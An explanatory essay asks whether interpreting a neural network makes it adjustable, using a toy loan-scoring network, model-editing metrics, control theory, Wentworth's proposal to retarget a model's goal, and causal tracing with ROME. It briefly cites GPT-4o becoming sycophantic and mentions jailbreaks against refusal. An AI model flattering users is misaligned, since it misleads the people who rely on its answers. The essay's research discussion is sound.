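# Whether interpreting a neural network makes it adjustable, and what interpretability research assumes about transparency

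## What it means to explain a neural network and to adjust it

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain, in human terms, how neural networks produce their outputs. Neural networks run chatbots, image classifiers and many of the systems that score loan applications or read medical scans. Developers design the training process that produces a network's behaviour, rather than programming that behaviour line by line. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that result.

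Interpretability research raises two hopes: that whoever understands a network can correct it, and that whoever can see inside a system can hold the people behind it to account. Both assume that knowing how a system works makes it possible to act on that knowledge, which could be false even when the knowledge is sound. Whether it is true depends largely on what counts as an explanation and what counts as a correction, which is easiest to see in a network small enough to read in full.

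### A network with six weights

Take a network that scores loan applications. It has two inputs, income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, both in tens of thousands of dollars. A middle layer holds two units. Each computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces any negative result with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 1\cdot x_1 - 1\cdot x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; -1\cdot x_1 + 2\cdot x_2)$$

An output layer combines the two into a score, and the lender approves the loan if the score is above zero:

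$$s = 2h_1 - 3h_2$$

The six multipliers (1, −1, −1, 2, 2 and −3) are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the lender uses the network. The values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are activations, which the network computes separately for each applicant. Ana earns 50,000 and owes 20,000, so her activations are 3 and 0, and her score is 6. Ben earns the same but owes 40,000. His activations are 1 and 3, his score is −7, and the lender turns him down.

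We can explain this network completely. The unit $h_1$ measures how far income exceeds debt, and $h_2$ becomes active once debt passes half of income. With a little algebra, we can show that the lender approves applicants if, and only if, their debt is below 62.5% of their income.

Language models are made of the same ingredients, but have too many for anyone to read. GPT-J, an older open model that researchers still use for many experiments, has about six billion weights. Its units are also unlikely to have tidy meanings like those of $h_1$ and $h_2$. Sharkey and colleagues report that single units in real networks tend to respond to several kinds of thing, so researchers often look instead for features, meaning units or combinations of activations that they take to stand for a concept. The mechanism may also be unlike anything a person would do. For example, one small network that learned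 clock arithmetic used Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves.

### What counts as an explanation

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) distinguishes three things people mean when they call a model transparent. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Decomposability requires each input, weight and calculation to have its own intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether someone can prove that training will always arrive at the same solution. The loan network is simulatable and decomposable. Whether it is algorithmically transparent depends on how the lender trained it, which can't be determined from the six numbers.

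Lipton argued that a model can have one of these properties without the others. A deep enough decision tree is harder to step through than a compact neural network. Decomposability is also less reliable than it seems. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency, so an analyst who reads that weight as the effect of vaccination may get the direction wrong. No one can guarantee in advance that training a modern deep learning model will work on a new problem.

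*One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, an online essay on AI alignment, points out that if simulatability requires a person to reproduce a model's decisions in reasonable time, no model that outperforms people can qualify. That would rule out Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead method for playing games, even though programmers understand the method perfectly well. The essay proposes a weaker standard, which is that after a few hours of study a person could run the algorithm with pen and blank paper, given enough time and without the model's numbers to hand. The rule about 62.5% of income meets this standard, while a memorised table of weights rightly fails it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) likewise observe that researchers with access to a large model already have its exact computation, which is a complete program of its behaviour,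 but nobody regards that as understanding the network.

Lipton contrasted all three kinds of transparency with post hoc explanations, which are produced after the fact and need not describe the mechanism. Examples include a written justification, a list of similar past cases, and a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Such explanations can be useful, and they are the only kind people offer for their own decisions, but they can also mislead. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, describes a test from 2018. Kim's team scrambled the weights of a trained image classifier until its predictions were random, and found that the saliency maps looked virtually the same as before. An engineer who used such a map to repair a classifier would be relying on an image that hardly depends on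 what the classifier learned.

In *Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, Hase calls an explanation plausible if it sounds like valid reasoning and faithful if it correctly represents the causal chain that leads to the output. The scrambled classifier's maps were plausible but not faithful. Mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the internal computations behind a behaviour, aims for faithful explanations. Sharkey and colleagues describe its main procedure as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and then test the proposal.

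### What counts as an adjustment

An adjustment is a deliberate change to a model that produces an intended change in behaviour and few unintended ones. Research on model editing, which changes selected weights to alter a specific fact or behaviour, has developed ways to measure this. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) sets out the usual scheme. A model with weights $\theta$ gives output $y$ for input $x$, and the editor wants output $a$ instead. The edited weights are $\theta'$. Three conditions follow, and *LOKI* (2026), which presents a method for editing one model many times, still treats them as standard. More recent work adds a fourth, durability.

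- Reliability: the intended change occurs, so $f(x,\theta') = a$.
- Generality: the change carries over to rephrased inputs, so $f(x',\theta') = a$ for every $x'$ that means the same as $x$.
- Locality: unrelated behaviour stays the same, so $f(z,\theta') = f(z,\theta)$ for any unrelated input $z$.
- Durability: the change lasts, so $f(x,\theta'') = a$ after later training has turned $\theta'$ into $\theta''$.

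Even reliability can be defined weakly or strictly. Pohl and colleagues scored four editing methods on GPT-J. On a collection of invented facts, MEMIT, which writes facts directly into chosen layers, came first with 0.866 when success required only that the model give the new answer a higher probability than the old one. It came last, with 0.312, when each piece of the new answer had to be the model's top choice. A looser test searches the model's reply for the expected word, so it can pass a reply that uses the word for another reason. One edited model, asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, wrote about the Italian parliament and then mentioned that he was born in Rome, and the reply counted as a success because it contained "Rome".

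Generality can also include facts that an edit implies. If someone edits a model to name Keir Starmer as the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. Hase reports that edits carry over to such implied facts less readily than to paraphrases, and that behaviour is harder to preserve on closely related inputs than on random ones. A locality test that samples only random inputs will therefore overstate how well an editing method preserves other behaviour.

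Edits need to last because companies keep training their models after release. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited models and then trained them further on unrelated material. When they made a thousand edits to Llama 2 with a method called AlphaEdit, the success rate was 93.23% before the further training. It fell to 50.45% after a light form of training that adds a small set of new weights, or to 24.36% when they retrained all the weights instead. The damage varies a great deal. For a thousand edits to GPT-J with another method, MEMIT, full retraining lowered the success rate only from 99.10% to 98.74%. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) offers a plausible reason why edits are fragile. An ordinary fact appears in many wordings during a model's original training and is probably stored across several layers, whereas an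 edit forces a single wording into one or a few.

People who want to change a model have four main means:

- Prompting places instructions or facts in the model's input and leaves its weights alone.
- Further training, or fine-tuning, shows the model new examples and lets the training procedure decide which weights to move.
- Model editing changes selected weights directly.
- Steering changes activations while the model runs, usually by adding a vector, which is a list of numbers, one for each activation.

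Suppose the lender wants to approve Ben. Editing the weight from −3 to −0.5 would lift his score to 0.5, but it would also move the cutoff for everybody from 62.5% of income to about 83%. This is a clean adjustment if the lender wanted a looser policy, but it fails on locality if the lender only wanted to make an exception for Ben, because it also approves every applicant between the two cutoffs. Whether those applicants count as unrelated depends only on the lender's intention. Steering could approve Ben without affecting anyone else, by subtracting 3 from $h_2$ while the network processes his application, which raises his score to 2. The effect would last only as long as someone kept making that subtraction.

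Anyone who has a neural network's weights can make any change to the network and test it by running the changed model, without an explanation of how the network works. An explanation might help them pick, out of billions of possible changes, the one that will have the effect they want, and predict how the changed model will respond to inputs nobody has tried.

Networks are often adjusted without help from interpretability. In Pohl and colleagues' tests, putting the new fact in the prompt scored 0.764 on a standard question set, compared with 0.727 for MEMIT. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) gives the commercial example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic. The company fixed it with better late-stage training and a better system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. As far as the public knows,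 nobody identified the weights or activations responsible.

### Definitions that answer the question too early

How researchers define understanding can partly settle, before any experiment, whether explaining a neural network makes it adjustable. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as more precise control. By this definition, researchers who use their knowledge of a mechanism to control a model have understood it, and no experiment could show otherwise. The definition doesn't guarantee that understanding brings control, because someone who can predict a model perfectly but cannot change it at all still understands it. But every such success in control still counts as a success for understanding, which makes the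 link between the two look stronger than anyone has shown it to be.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) come closer to including control in the definition of an explanation. They count an explanation as faithful if intervening on the components it names produces the predicted changes and leaves unrelated behaviour intact, which already covers most of reliability and locality. Elsewhere in the paper, they distinguish explanation from control. They define an insight as a finding about a model and an action as a decision that someone would not have taken without the insight, and they complain that much of the field produces insights without actions.

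Definitions can also rule out a link between interpreting a model and improving it. Potts describes sceptics who define interpretability as analysis alone, and he replies that this is too narrow. He counts free-form, ad hoc study of how networks learn as interpretability work. By that standard, even the repair of GPT-4o might qualify, since OpenAI found the causes of the problem through that kind of analysis. Hase defines interpretability and control separately. A model is interpretable if people can form accurate beliefs about how it works, and controllable if they can specify certain outputs for certain inputs. This leaves open whether interpretability leads to control.

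Kim draws a similar line with two overlapping circles, one for the concepts people have (H) and one for the concepts machines have (M). The part of M outside H contains things like AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In an invited talk at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, Kim used "interpretability" for bringing what the machine has learned to people and "controllability" for bringing the machine closer to human concepts. An experiment Kim described in the earlier talk shows that the first can happen without the second. The team extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then played differently, while AlphaZero itself did not change. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues,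 2025) argues that human understanding of machines is worth having in itself, whereas most interpretability research has treated it as a route to debugging or trust.

Kim has also argued the opposite, writing with Hewitt and colleagues that understanding and control are often "two sides of the same coin" because both consist in passing concepts between people and machines. To demonstrate this, they added invented words to a language model's vocabulary without changing its weights. One word stands for a human idea about how long a reply should be, and people use it to control length. Another stands for the model's own standard of a good reply, which people can learn about by using the word. The same technique therefore serves both control and understanding. But the team made the length word from examples of preferred replies, without needing an account of how the model handles length, so the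 demonstration does not show that an explanation yields control.

### Two inferences to test

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, states the more technical of the two hopes in *on optimism for interpretability*, which is that interpretability should let people fix a model as well as find what is wrong with it. Its example is again the sycophancy of GPT-4o. OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off before release, and Goodfire suggests that better tools might have let them find the cause. The inference from explanation to adjustment runs as follows.

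1. Researchers have a correct explanation of how a model produces some behaviour.
2. A correct explanation picks out the weights or activations on which the behaviour depends.
3. Whoever holds the model can change those weights or activations.
4. A change that follows the explanation alters the behaviour as intended, carries over to rephrased inputs, leaves other behaviour alone and lasts.
5. Therefore whoever holds the model and the explanation can adjust the behaviour.

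Premise 3 is easy to accept. The argument depends mainly on premises 2 and 4, which hold in the loan network because anyone can use algebra to work out every consequence of a change. They are much less certain where one unit contributes to many behaviours.

The inference from interpretability to accountability concerns people who usually do not have the model's weights. Accountability here means that someone must answer for a system to others who can demand a remedy or impose a sanction. Lipton gives the ordinary example of a loan applicant who learns that a refusal rested on a flawed premise and might contest it in the hope of overturning the decision. Suppose that Ben owes 20,000 but a clerk typed 40,000. An explanation of his score would lead him to the error, and with the right figure he would score 6, like Ana. He would still need the lender to reopen his file. The inference therefore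 depends on a step from technical progress to levers for governance, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems and critics of transparency have long disputed.

1. Disclosure, or an interpretability tool, lets people see how a system works inside.
2. People who see how it works can tell how it reached a decision and whether the decision was faulty.
3. People who know of a fault can demand an answer and a remedy from whoever is responsible.
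4. Whoever is responsible has to respond, because someone can compel a remedy or impose a sanction.
5. Therefore seeing inside a system makes the people responsible for it accountable.

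## Does understanding a mechanism imply the power to change it?

The best argument that understanding a mechanism implies the power to change it starts from an account of explanation that James Woodward, a philosopher of science, proposed in 2003. He argued that to explain an outcome is to show how it would have differed if something else had differed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes the account this way: C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a change to C that can affect E only through C. A good explanation lets us answer many what-if questions about such changes. For example, Coulomb's law explains the strength of the electric field around a straight charged wire, and it also gives the strength if the wire is bent into a loop. The wire's colour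 doesn't explain the field's strength, because repainting the wire wouldn't change the field.

If explanations are like this, whoever has one already has a list of changes and their effects. The loan network shows how direct the link can be. Call the output weight on $h_2$ $-c$, so that $c = 3$ in the trained network, and let $r$ be an applicant's debt as a share of income. For each unit of income, $h_1$ is $1 - r$ and $h_2$ is $2r - 1$ near the cutoff. The score is zero where $2(1-r) = c(2r-1)$, which puts the cutoff at

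$$r^* = \frac{2+c}{2+2c}$$

With $c = 3$, this gives a cutoff of 62.5%. A lender who wants a cutoff of 75% can solve the same equation for $c$, get 1, and change the weight from −3 to −1 without trying any other value.

An explanation of this kind holds only over a range of changes, which Woodward calls its invariance. Hooke's law relates a spring's pull to its extension until someone stretches the spring too far. The cutoff equation fails when $c$ becomes negative. At $c = -0.5$, the equation gives a cutoff of 150% of income, but the network has no cutoff because both units now raise the score and the lender approves everyone.

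Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that a good enough mechanistic explanation of a large network lets experts predict its behavior in new situations and control it through targeted interventions. Their main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Chris Olah and colleagues found a group of neurons, spread over five early layers, that detects curves. The group has about 50,000 weights, but its method can be described in a few sentences. It combines edges into fragments of lines, the fragments into lines and early curves, and those into curves. One of the researchers then used this description to set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

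That is impressive evidence that the explanation was right. Someone who can write the weights from an explanation can presumably write different ones too. But the researchers rebuilt the detector rather than altering it in place, so the test doesn't show whether a change inside InceptionV1 would have left the rest of the classifier's behaviour unchanged.

Kästner and Crook also describe CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers traced this to neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explanation let them predict which other labels would fool the model, which is valuable but doesn't by itself provide a way to remove the error.

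### Changes that nobody can make

Woodward's definition requires only that an intervention be possible in a broad sense. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although nobody can move the moon. There may not even be a physical process that could change the moon's pull without also affecting the tides directly, because any body massive enough to move the moon would also pull on the sea. According to the encyclopedia's entry *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward replies that we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if the moon's pull were different, and that this is enough to make the causal claim true.

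I think this reply is right about causes, since astronomy would otherwise have hardly any. But it weakens the argument for control, because a correct explanation has to describe a change and its effect, but nobody has to be able to make that change.

Explanations may not all be causal in Woodward's sense. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that four other accounts of explanation apply to neural networks as they do to the rest of science. On one of them, a fact explains an event if it makes the event probable. A patient's mutated BRCA1 gene explains her breast cancer because women with the mutation are more likely to get it. By that standard, we could explain a chatbot's refusal by pointing out that it refuses 95% of requests that mention explosives. This may be true and useful, but we can't learn from it what to change. A falling barometer also makes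 a storm more probable, but pushing the needle back up won't prevent the storm, because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather.

Erasmus and colleagues accept that Woodward's account can help with some questions about AI. They reject it as a test of explainability because they think it requires deeper or more satisfying explanations, when a shallow explanation is still an explanation. If they are right, the argument from explanation to control fails at its first step. Someone who accepts Woodward's account can keep the argument, but must then check whether the findings that interpretability researchers call explanations are causal.

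### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) checks interpretability claims against the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question. Evidence from a lower rung cannot establish a claim on a higher one. The paper's worked example is refusal, in which a chatbot turns down harmful requests.

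- **Observation.** Researchers find that they can predict from the activations in some layer whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal is readable there. It does not show that the layer produces refusal, because an earlier layer could be driving both, as air pressure drives the barometer and the storm.
- **Intervention.** Researchers overwrite those activations, and the model refuses more or less often. This shows that changing the layer changes refusal on the prompts they tried. It does not show that they have found the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.
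- **Counterfactual.** Researchers take one jailbreak that worked and ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse it. An answer covers that single run, and extending it to other prompts takes a further model of how the parts depend on one another.

It is easier to check what would have happened if a network's activation had been different than if a patient's treatment had been. Anyone with the weights can rerun a prompt with one number changed, but a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to check. To find out what a model would have said if it had not recognised a request as harmful, researchers must know which activations amount to recognising harm, and that is usually what they were trying to discover.

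The same difficulty affects steering. Suppose researchers add a vector to a model's activations, and the model refuses more often as they increase the vector's strength. Joshi and colleagues accept that the vector can then be used to control refusal, but deny that this shows the model represents refusal, meaning that its own computation uses an internal variable for it. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the effect may depend on a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

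In the loan network, subtracting 3 from $h_2$ got Ben approved. Adding 4 to $h_1$ would also have got him approved, with a score of 1. The network contains no "trust in the applicant", though someone who found either change might claim to have discovered it. For stronger evidence, Joshi and colleagues would want the vector to also work on other kinds of prompts, act on a narrow part of the activations, and combine predictably with other interventions.

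A part that can change a behaviour is not necessarily a part that the behaviour needs. If overwriting some components alters the output, they are sufficient to alter it, but the model may have other ways to produce the same result. A repair that disables one mechanism may therefore leave another working.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half can be read as stronger than their evidence supports. The count depends on how they ranked verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, and they blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable results. Still, readers can't tell from the verb alone whether a finding offers a way to change the network.

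Neel Nanda and other pragmatists in the field would ask why any of this matters if the steering works. They propose choosing test tasks where success would bring researchers closer to the final goal, and judging methods by their results. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about other conditions only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the test but fail later. This reply shows that people who can control a model without explaining it lack a way to predict where that control will fail, though it doesn't show that control requires an explanation. How much they need to know may depend on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering might require finding only the right group of dimensions, while editing a stored fact requires telling the individual elements apart.

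### Inferring a state and moving it

Engineers have long treated seeing into a system and acting on it as separate abilities. Around 1960 Rudolf Kalman, a founder of modern control theory, gave each of them an exact test. Take a system whose internal state $x$ changes step by step:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t \qquad y_t = Cx_t$$

The engineer chooses the input $u$ and reads the measurement $y$. The matrix $A$ describes how the state develops by itself, $B$ how the input enters, and $C$ what the sensor picks up. The system is observable if a series of measurements fixes the state, and controllable if a series of inputs can bring the state to any value. For a state made of two numbers, each test comes down to whether a small matrix has rank 2, meaning that neither of its rows is a multiple of the other. Let

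$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The observability matrix stacks $C$ on $CA$, and the controllability matrix sets $B$ beside $AB$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0.9 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\text{(rank 2)} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} B & AB \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\text{(rank 1)}$$

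Suppose the state starts at (2, 4) and the engineer applies no input. The sensor reads 6 and then 3.8. Only one pair of numbers satisfies both $x_1 + x_2 = 6$ and $0.9x_1 + 0.5x_2 = 3.8$, so the engineer can work out that the state began at (2, 4). But the input reaches only the first number, so the second will fall from 4 to 2, 1 and 0.5 whatever the engineer does. The engineer knows every coefficient, can infer the whole state, and can say exactly how the readings would differ if the second number were larger, but none of that knowledge helps to change that number.

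Now let $B = (1, 1)$ and $C = (1, 0)$, with the input reaching both numbers and the sensor reading only the first. The ranks swap:

$$\begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\text{(rank 1)} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} B & AB \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\text{(rank 2)}$$

Starting from (0, 0), inputs of −10 and then 9 bring the state to (0, 4). The sensor reads 0, −10 and 0 along the way. It would give the same readings if the state's second number had started at 100, so the engineer can change that number but can never determine its value from the sensor.

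The analogy fails for anyone who has a neural network's weights. They can read every activation and overwrite it, as if $B$ had a separate input for each number in the state. They can even rewrite $A$, which control theory normally takes as given. Any network therefore passes both of Kalman's tests, however poorly we understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. They point out that it still isn't obvious how such low-level knowledge becomes an ability to predict and control the whole system.

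Kalman's engineer knows the target state, (0, 4), but the interpretability researcher has no known target. A developer who wants an honest model does not know which weights or activations would make it honest, or which other behaviours depend on them. The analogy still fits people with less access. A customer who can only send prompts and read replies has a narrow $B$ and a narrow $C$, and may be unable to change something that a published paper fully explains.

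### Explained or adjustable, both or neither

Since neither ability guarantees the other, there should be examples of all four combinations.

| | Adjustable | Not adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| **Explained** | The loan network's cutoff | An exception for Ben alone, made by changing the six weights |
| **Not explained** | GPT-4o's sycophancy | A chatbot's susceptibility to new jailbreaks |

No choice of the six weights can make an exception for Ben, and the explanation shows why. Doubling an applicant's income and debt doubles both activations and therefore the score, so the score's sign stays the same whatever the weights are. Ben earns 50,000 and owes 40,000, so any weights that approve him will also approve someone who earns 100,000 and owes 80,000. Steering can make the exception, but only if somebody outside the network decides whose application to steer. Otherwise the lender needs a different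 network, perhaps one with savings as a third input. The explanation doesn't give the lender a way to change the outcome, but it is still useful because it saves the lender from searching for weights that don't exist.

OpenAI stopped GPT-4o's sycophancy by withdrawing the update that had made it worse and going back to an earlier version, which can be done without understanding the network. Training doesn't require that understanding either. It computes how much a tiny increase in each weight would change the result that the developers want, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that helps. Suppose the lender trains the loan network to give Ben a higher score. For the weights 1, −1, −1, 2, 2 and −3, the effects on his score per unit of increase are 10, 8, −15, −12, 1 and 3. If the lender moves each weight by 0.02 times its effect, the new weights are 1.2, −0.84, −1.3, 1.76,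 2.02 and −2.94. Ben's score rises from −7 to about 3.7, and he gets his loan without the lender needing to know what $h_1$ or $h_2$ measures.

The lender has also unintentionally moved the cutoff to about 91% of income. Real training does less damage than this single step because it uses many examples, including examples of behaviour that should stay the same. But developers learn what else has changed only through the tests they run afterwards.

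A follower of Woodward could object that training does use explanations, since those six effects are answers to what-if questions. That is true, but the answers cover only small changes and one applicant, and the procedure discards them after every step. If they count as an explanation, no person has to read or understand it.

Jailbreaks belong in the last cell for now, because nobody has explained refusal well enough to foresee every new one or found a change to the model that stops them all. Developers can still train a model against a jailbreak once they have seen it.

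### Retargeting the search

The boldest proposal for using an explanation of a network to change it is *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), subtitled "Just Retarget the Search", by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, is commonly divided into choosing the right target (outer alignment) and making sure that the system really pursues it (inner alignment). Wentworth argued that good enough interpretability tools would solve inner alignment outright.

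1. Training gives the system a general-purpose search process, which takes in a goal and returns a plan.
2. The system also has an internal concept of something its developers would want it to pursue, such as what the user intends, and researchers can find both this concept and the place where the search gets its goal.
3. Researchers can replace the goal, by rewiring the search or setting its input so that it aims at that concept.
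4. Therefore researchers can make the system pursue the target they have chosen.

The first premise has drawn the most criticism. Wentworth defended it in a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle first solves smaller problems, such as getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and can use the same method for each by changing the destination. A search process that accepts any destination can therefore call itself. Wentworth argued that training favours compact solutions, and that one reusable process takes up less of a network than many specialised ones. One commenter disputed the claim about compactness, arguing that training favours small weights rather than short descriptions.

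Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on the original essay that the premise is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments. Shah also thought that search takes too much computation, since a model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, but then the hard part would be coming up with those ten, and changing the goal by which the model picks among them might not achieve much. Practical search methods rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look, and Shah expected a trained network's heuristics to be tailored to its original goal. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program. If someone changed its goal from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible, its rules for spotting winning moves and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

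Wentworth answered that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a helpful guide to any destination, because it is the length of the shortest route if we ignore the walls. People can also take on very different tasks without learning new heuristics for each. Shah came to accept that a trained network could plausibly be structured as Wentworth described, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to what they were trained on.

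*Searching for Search* (2022) raises a more basic doubt about whether we know what counts as search inside a network. Today's language models work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they certainly plan in some sense, but they may not keep a goal in one place where somebody could replace it. The loan network has a definite cutoff of 62.5%, but that number results from all six weights together and isn't stored anywhere in the network. Interpretability can discover whether a network has a separate place for its goal, but it can't create such a place in a network without one.

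For the second premise, Wentworth relied on the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly that different minds studying the same world arrive at the same concepts. His example in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules soon wipe out everything anyone could know about the gas except a few quantities, such as the number of molecules and their total energy, so a human and an alien would both describe the gas in those terms.

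Human values may be less like a gas. A commenter on the update objected that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds are built, and may not come naturally to an AI. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) grants that a model may have concepts corresponding to what we care about, but warns that they could be very fuzzy. The model's goal may also be hard to find, because researchers can't show a model pictures of its own intentions the way they can show it pictures of dogs to locate its concept of a dog.

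Wentworth conceded part of this from the start. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in a model's internal language than "human values", and that researchers would have to compose the target in that language rather than find it ready-made. More than three years later, the update still lists retargeting as the plan and natural abstraction as the main obstacle. It describes how networks represent such concepts as a largely unresolved question.

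Shah asked what would happen to the part of the system that normally decides what to search for if the goal were replaced. A capable system constantly sets itself new subgoals, and fixing its goal in place might cripple it. Wentworth answered that researchers should change only the outermost goal and let the system set subgoals in pursuit of it. The commenter who raised Stockfish worried that a retargeted system would lose to systems still pursuing the goals they were trained for, by a margin like that between modern deep learning and the methods it displaced. Another commenter replied that anyone with such good tools could retarget all the AI systems that matter, which would then serve human values inefficiently but well enough.

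Even if all three premises hold, somebody must still choose the target. Wentworth said he would not want to try the method on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. One commenter suggested a more modest use of the same tools, in which developers who could read a model's goal but not replace it would retrain the model with different settings, checking the goal each time, until they found the one they wanted. Training would make all the changes, and developers would use the explanation only to decide when to stop.

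## Does finding where a fact is stored show where to edit it?

Wentworth's plan depends on finding a network's goal, which nobody yet knows how to do. Facts are easier to work with. A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" must have that information somewhere in its weights, and anyone can check whether an edit has changed the answer to "Paris". Model editing has therefore become the main test of whether localization (identifying the part of a network responsible for a behaviour or stored fact) shows researchers where to make a change.

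### Tracing a fact

Most of this work goes back to causal tracing, a method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a set of activations for each token at every layer. The two main parts of each layer are attention, which copies information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token by itself. An MLP has the same design as the loan network, with a middle layer of units and a set of output weights, but with thousands of units.

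Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same sentence. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) repeated the procedure on GPT-J, and the figures below are for that model.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally while researchers record its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" as they enter the model. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001, because the model has lost most of the information about the subject.
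3. In the restored run, researchers add the noise again but overwrite the activations at one token and layer with those from the clean run. The model then computes the remaining layers as usual.

The tracing effect is the amount by which the restored activations raise the probability of the right answer:

$$\text{tracing effect} = p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

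Here $o$ is the right answer, $s_{\text{noise}}$ is the noisy subject, $r$ is the rest of the sentence, and $v_{t,\ell}$ is the set of clean activations at token $t$ and layer $\ell$. If restoring one layer raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.4, the effect would be 0.399, or about 43% of the probability lost to the noise. Researchers repeat this for every token and layer to map where the information is as the model processes the sentence.

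Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the input lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one internal state to its original value, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this came from MLPs, whose effect at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers carries those facts to the end of the sentence.

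### Rewriting the fact

Meng and colleagues tested this account with an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats the output weights $W$ of one MLP as a memory. The activations of the MLP's middle units act as a key $k$, and the memory returns the value $Wk$. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps.

1. Find the key. ROME runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the activations of the middle units at the last token.
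2. Find the new value. ROME searches for an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris", while changing its completion of "The Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
3. Change the weights so that the key returns the new value, with as little disturbance to other keys as possible.

The last step has an exact solution. If $k_*$ is the key and $v_*$ the new value, the new weights are

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

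where $C$ summarises the keys that the layer produces on a sample of Wikipedia text. The added part is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.

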